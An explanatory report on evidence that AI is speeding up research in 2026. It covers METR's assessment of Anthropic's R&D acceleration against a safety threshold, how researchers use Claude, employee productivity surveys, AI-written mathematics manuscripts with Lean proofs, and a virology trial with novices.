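There is less evidence about who chooses research questions, but most of it suggests that people still do. OpenAI says this is true at its own company. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's staff scored them. Designing a test is a small version of choosing what to study, because a good test has to measure something important that earlier tests missed. The staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash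 Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Scientists' habits fit these results. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic compared 129,000 of them, all outside its programming tool, with how researchers divide their working time:

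| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Ideas and hypotheses made up only 2.1% of the other 78,000 sessions, which used the programming tool Claude Code. The share for data collection is low partly because much of it happens in laboratories and in the field, where a chatbot can't do the work. Coming up with ideas needs no equipment, so its low share needs a different explanation. Scientists may think Claude's ideas are poor, or they may enjoy this part of the job and want to keep it.

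One session might save a minute and another a month, so the share of sessions doesn't measure the share of work done. Use also varies widely by field. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, so their experience is a poor guide to most other fields.

### Has AI research become faster?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company's safety policy includes a threshold based on such a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than, say, more computing power.

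The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold.

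METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

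That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, with released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He reports that adding the unreleased models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

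METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the 1.9-fold speedup, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that rate by about 60%. So even if METR's central figures are right, AI alone did not double the average rate of progress over the year. It may have come closer by October, because METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown.

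Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two other reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier growth rate used for comparison may have been unusually low. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic.

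Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had an interest in looking fast because it was about to sell shares, but also in staying just below its safety threshold, which was set at a factor of two.

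#### What employees say

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

METR (2026) had already found in May that the employee survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's 2025 trial had also shown that people's impressions of how much AI helps them can be wrong. Experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

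Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that doubling progress would nevertheless require a figure near 12. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or six- to ninefold. She widens this range to between four and nine to allow for uncertainty about the speedup. She then raises her estimate to about ten because keeping up the pace takes more labour as ideas get harder to find.

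The match with the polls is not strong confirmation, because each step depends heavily on its assumptions. Her factor of 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms had supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, 4.5× a year for compute and 3× for algorithms, the factor would be 3.4, and squaring it would give over 11 before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If labour counted for only a third of the input, the exponent would be three instead of two and her range would become 16 to 27. If AI caused only part of the acceleration, her estimate would be lower.

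Both figures also concern people working with AI. According to METR's report, AI could not yet make major contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this and changed its mind several times during the investigation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the results rule out only the strongest claims that a lack of compute holds research back, since a shortage could still appear later.

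#### One company or the whole field?

Evidence from one company can't show that AI research as a whole has sped up. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among released models rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Released models lag behind internal ones, so an acceleration that began in 2026 might not be visible yet.

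AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method before AI did much of their work.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extended trends in benchmark scores to predict that by 2030 AI could write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians formalise proof sketches, and answer open-ended questions about biological laboratory methods. Kirgis and colleagues' agents came close to the software forecast four years early, at least for AI research.

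Progress in mathematics was even faster. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected set. These problems have definite answers that a program can check, so the score measures how well a model solves problems that mathematicians have posed.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. This goes well beyond helping mathematicians formalise their sketches. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. A reader needs to trust only that program, not whoever wrote the proof.

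Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims to prove, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. The results without Lean proofs need human referees, and OpenAI warned that those results could contain errors. Each area has few specialists to check the hundreds of long manuscripts, so checking may become the slow step.

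Mathematics is the field outside AI where machines have most clearly gone beyond routine tasks. It suits them unusually well because it needs no experiments and a proof can be checked completely. Neither the number of manuscripts nor the share of preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution shows whether the field is advancing faster, because neither measures how many of the results other mathematicians will build on.

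### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed less than the announcement suggested, although it could still have added to what the group knew. Judging how much of any claimed AI discovery is new requires a record of all the information the model had received, including from its users.

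A randomised trial avoids this problem, because it compares people with and without AI instead of tracing where an idea came from. In a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use language models, and the other had only the Internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group.

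So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% without AI), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit.

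The trial also tested novices, who had to learn manual skills that written answers cannot teach, and it used models from mid-2025. Experienced biologists using late-2026 models might gain much more. But the trial is a useful check on Epoch AI's biology forecast, which concerned answering questions about laboratory methods. The 2025 models could already answer many such questions well, but they did not help more novices complete the work.
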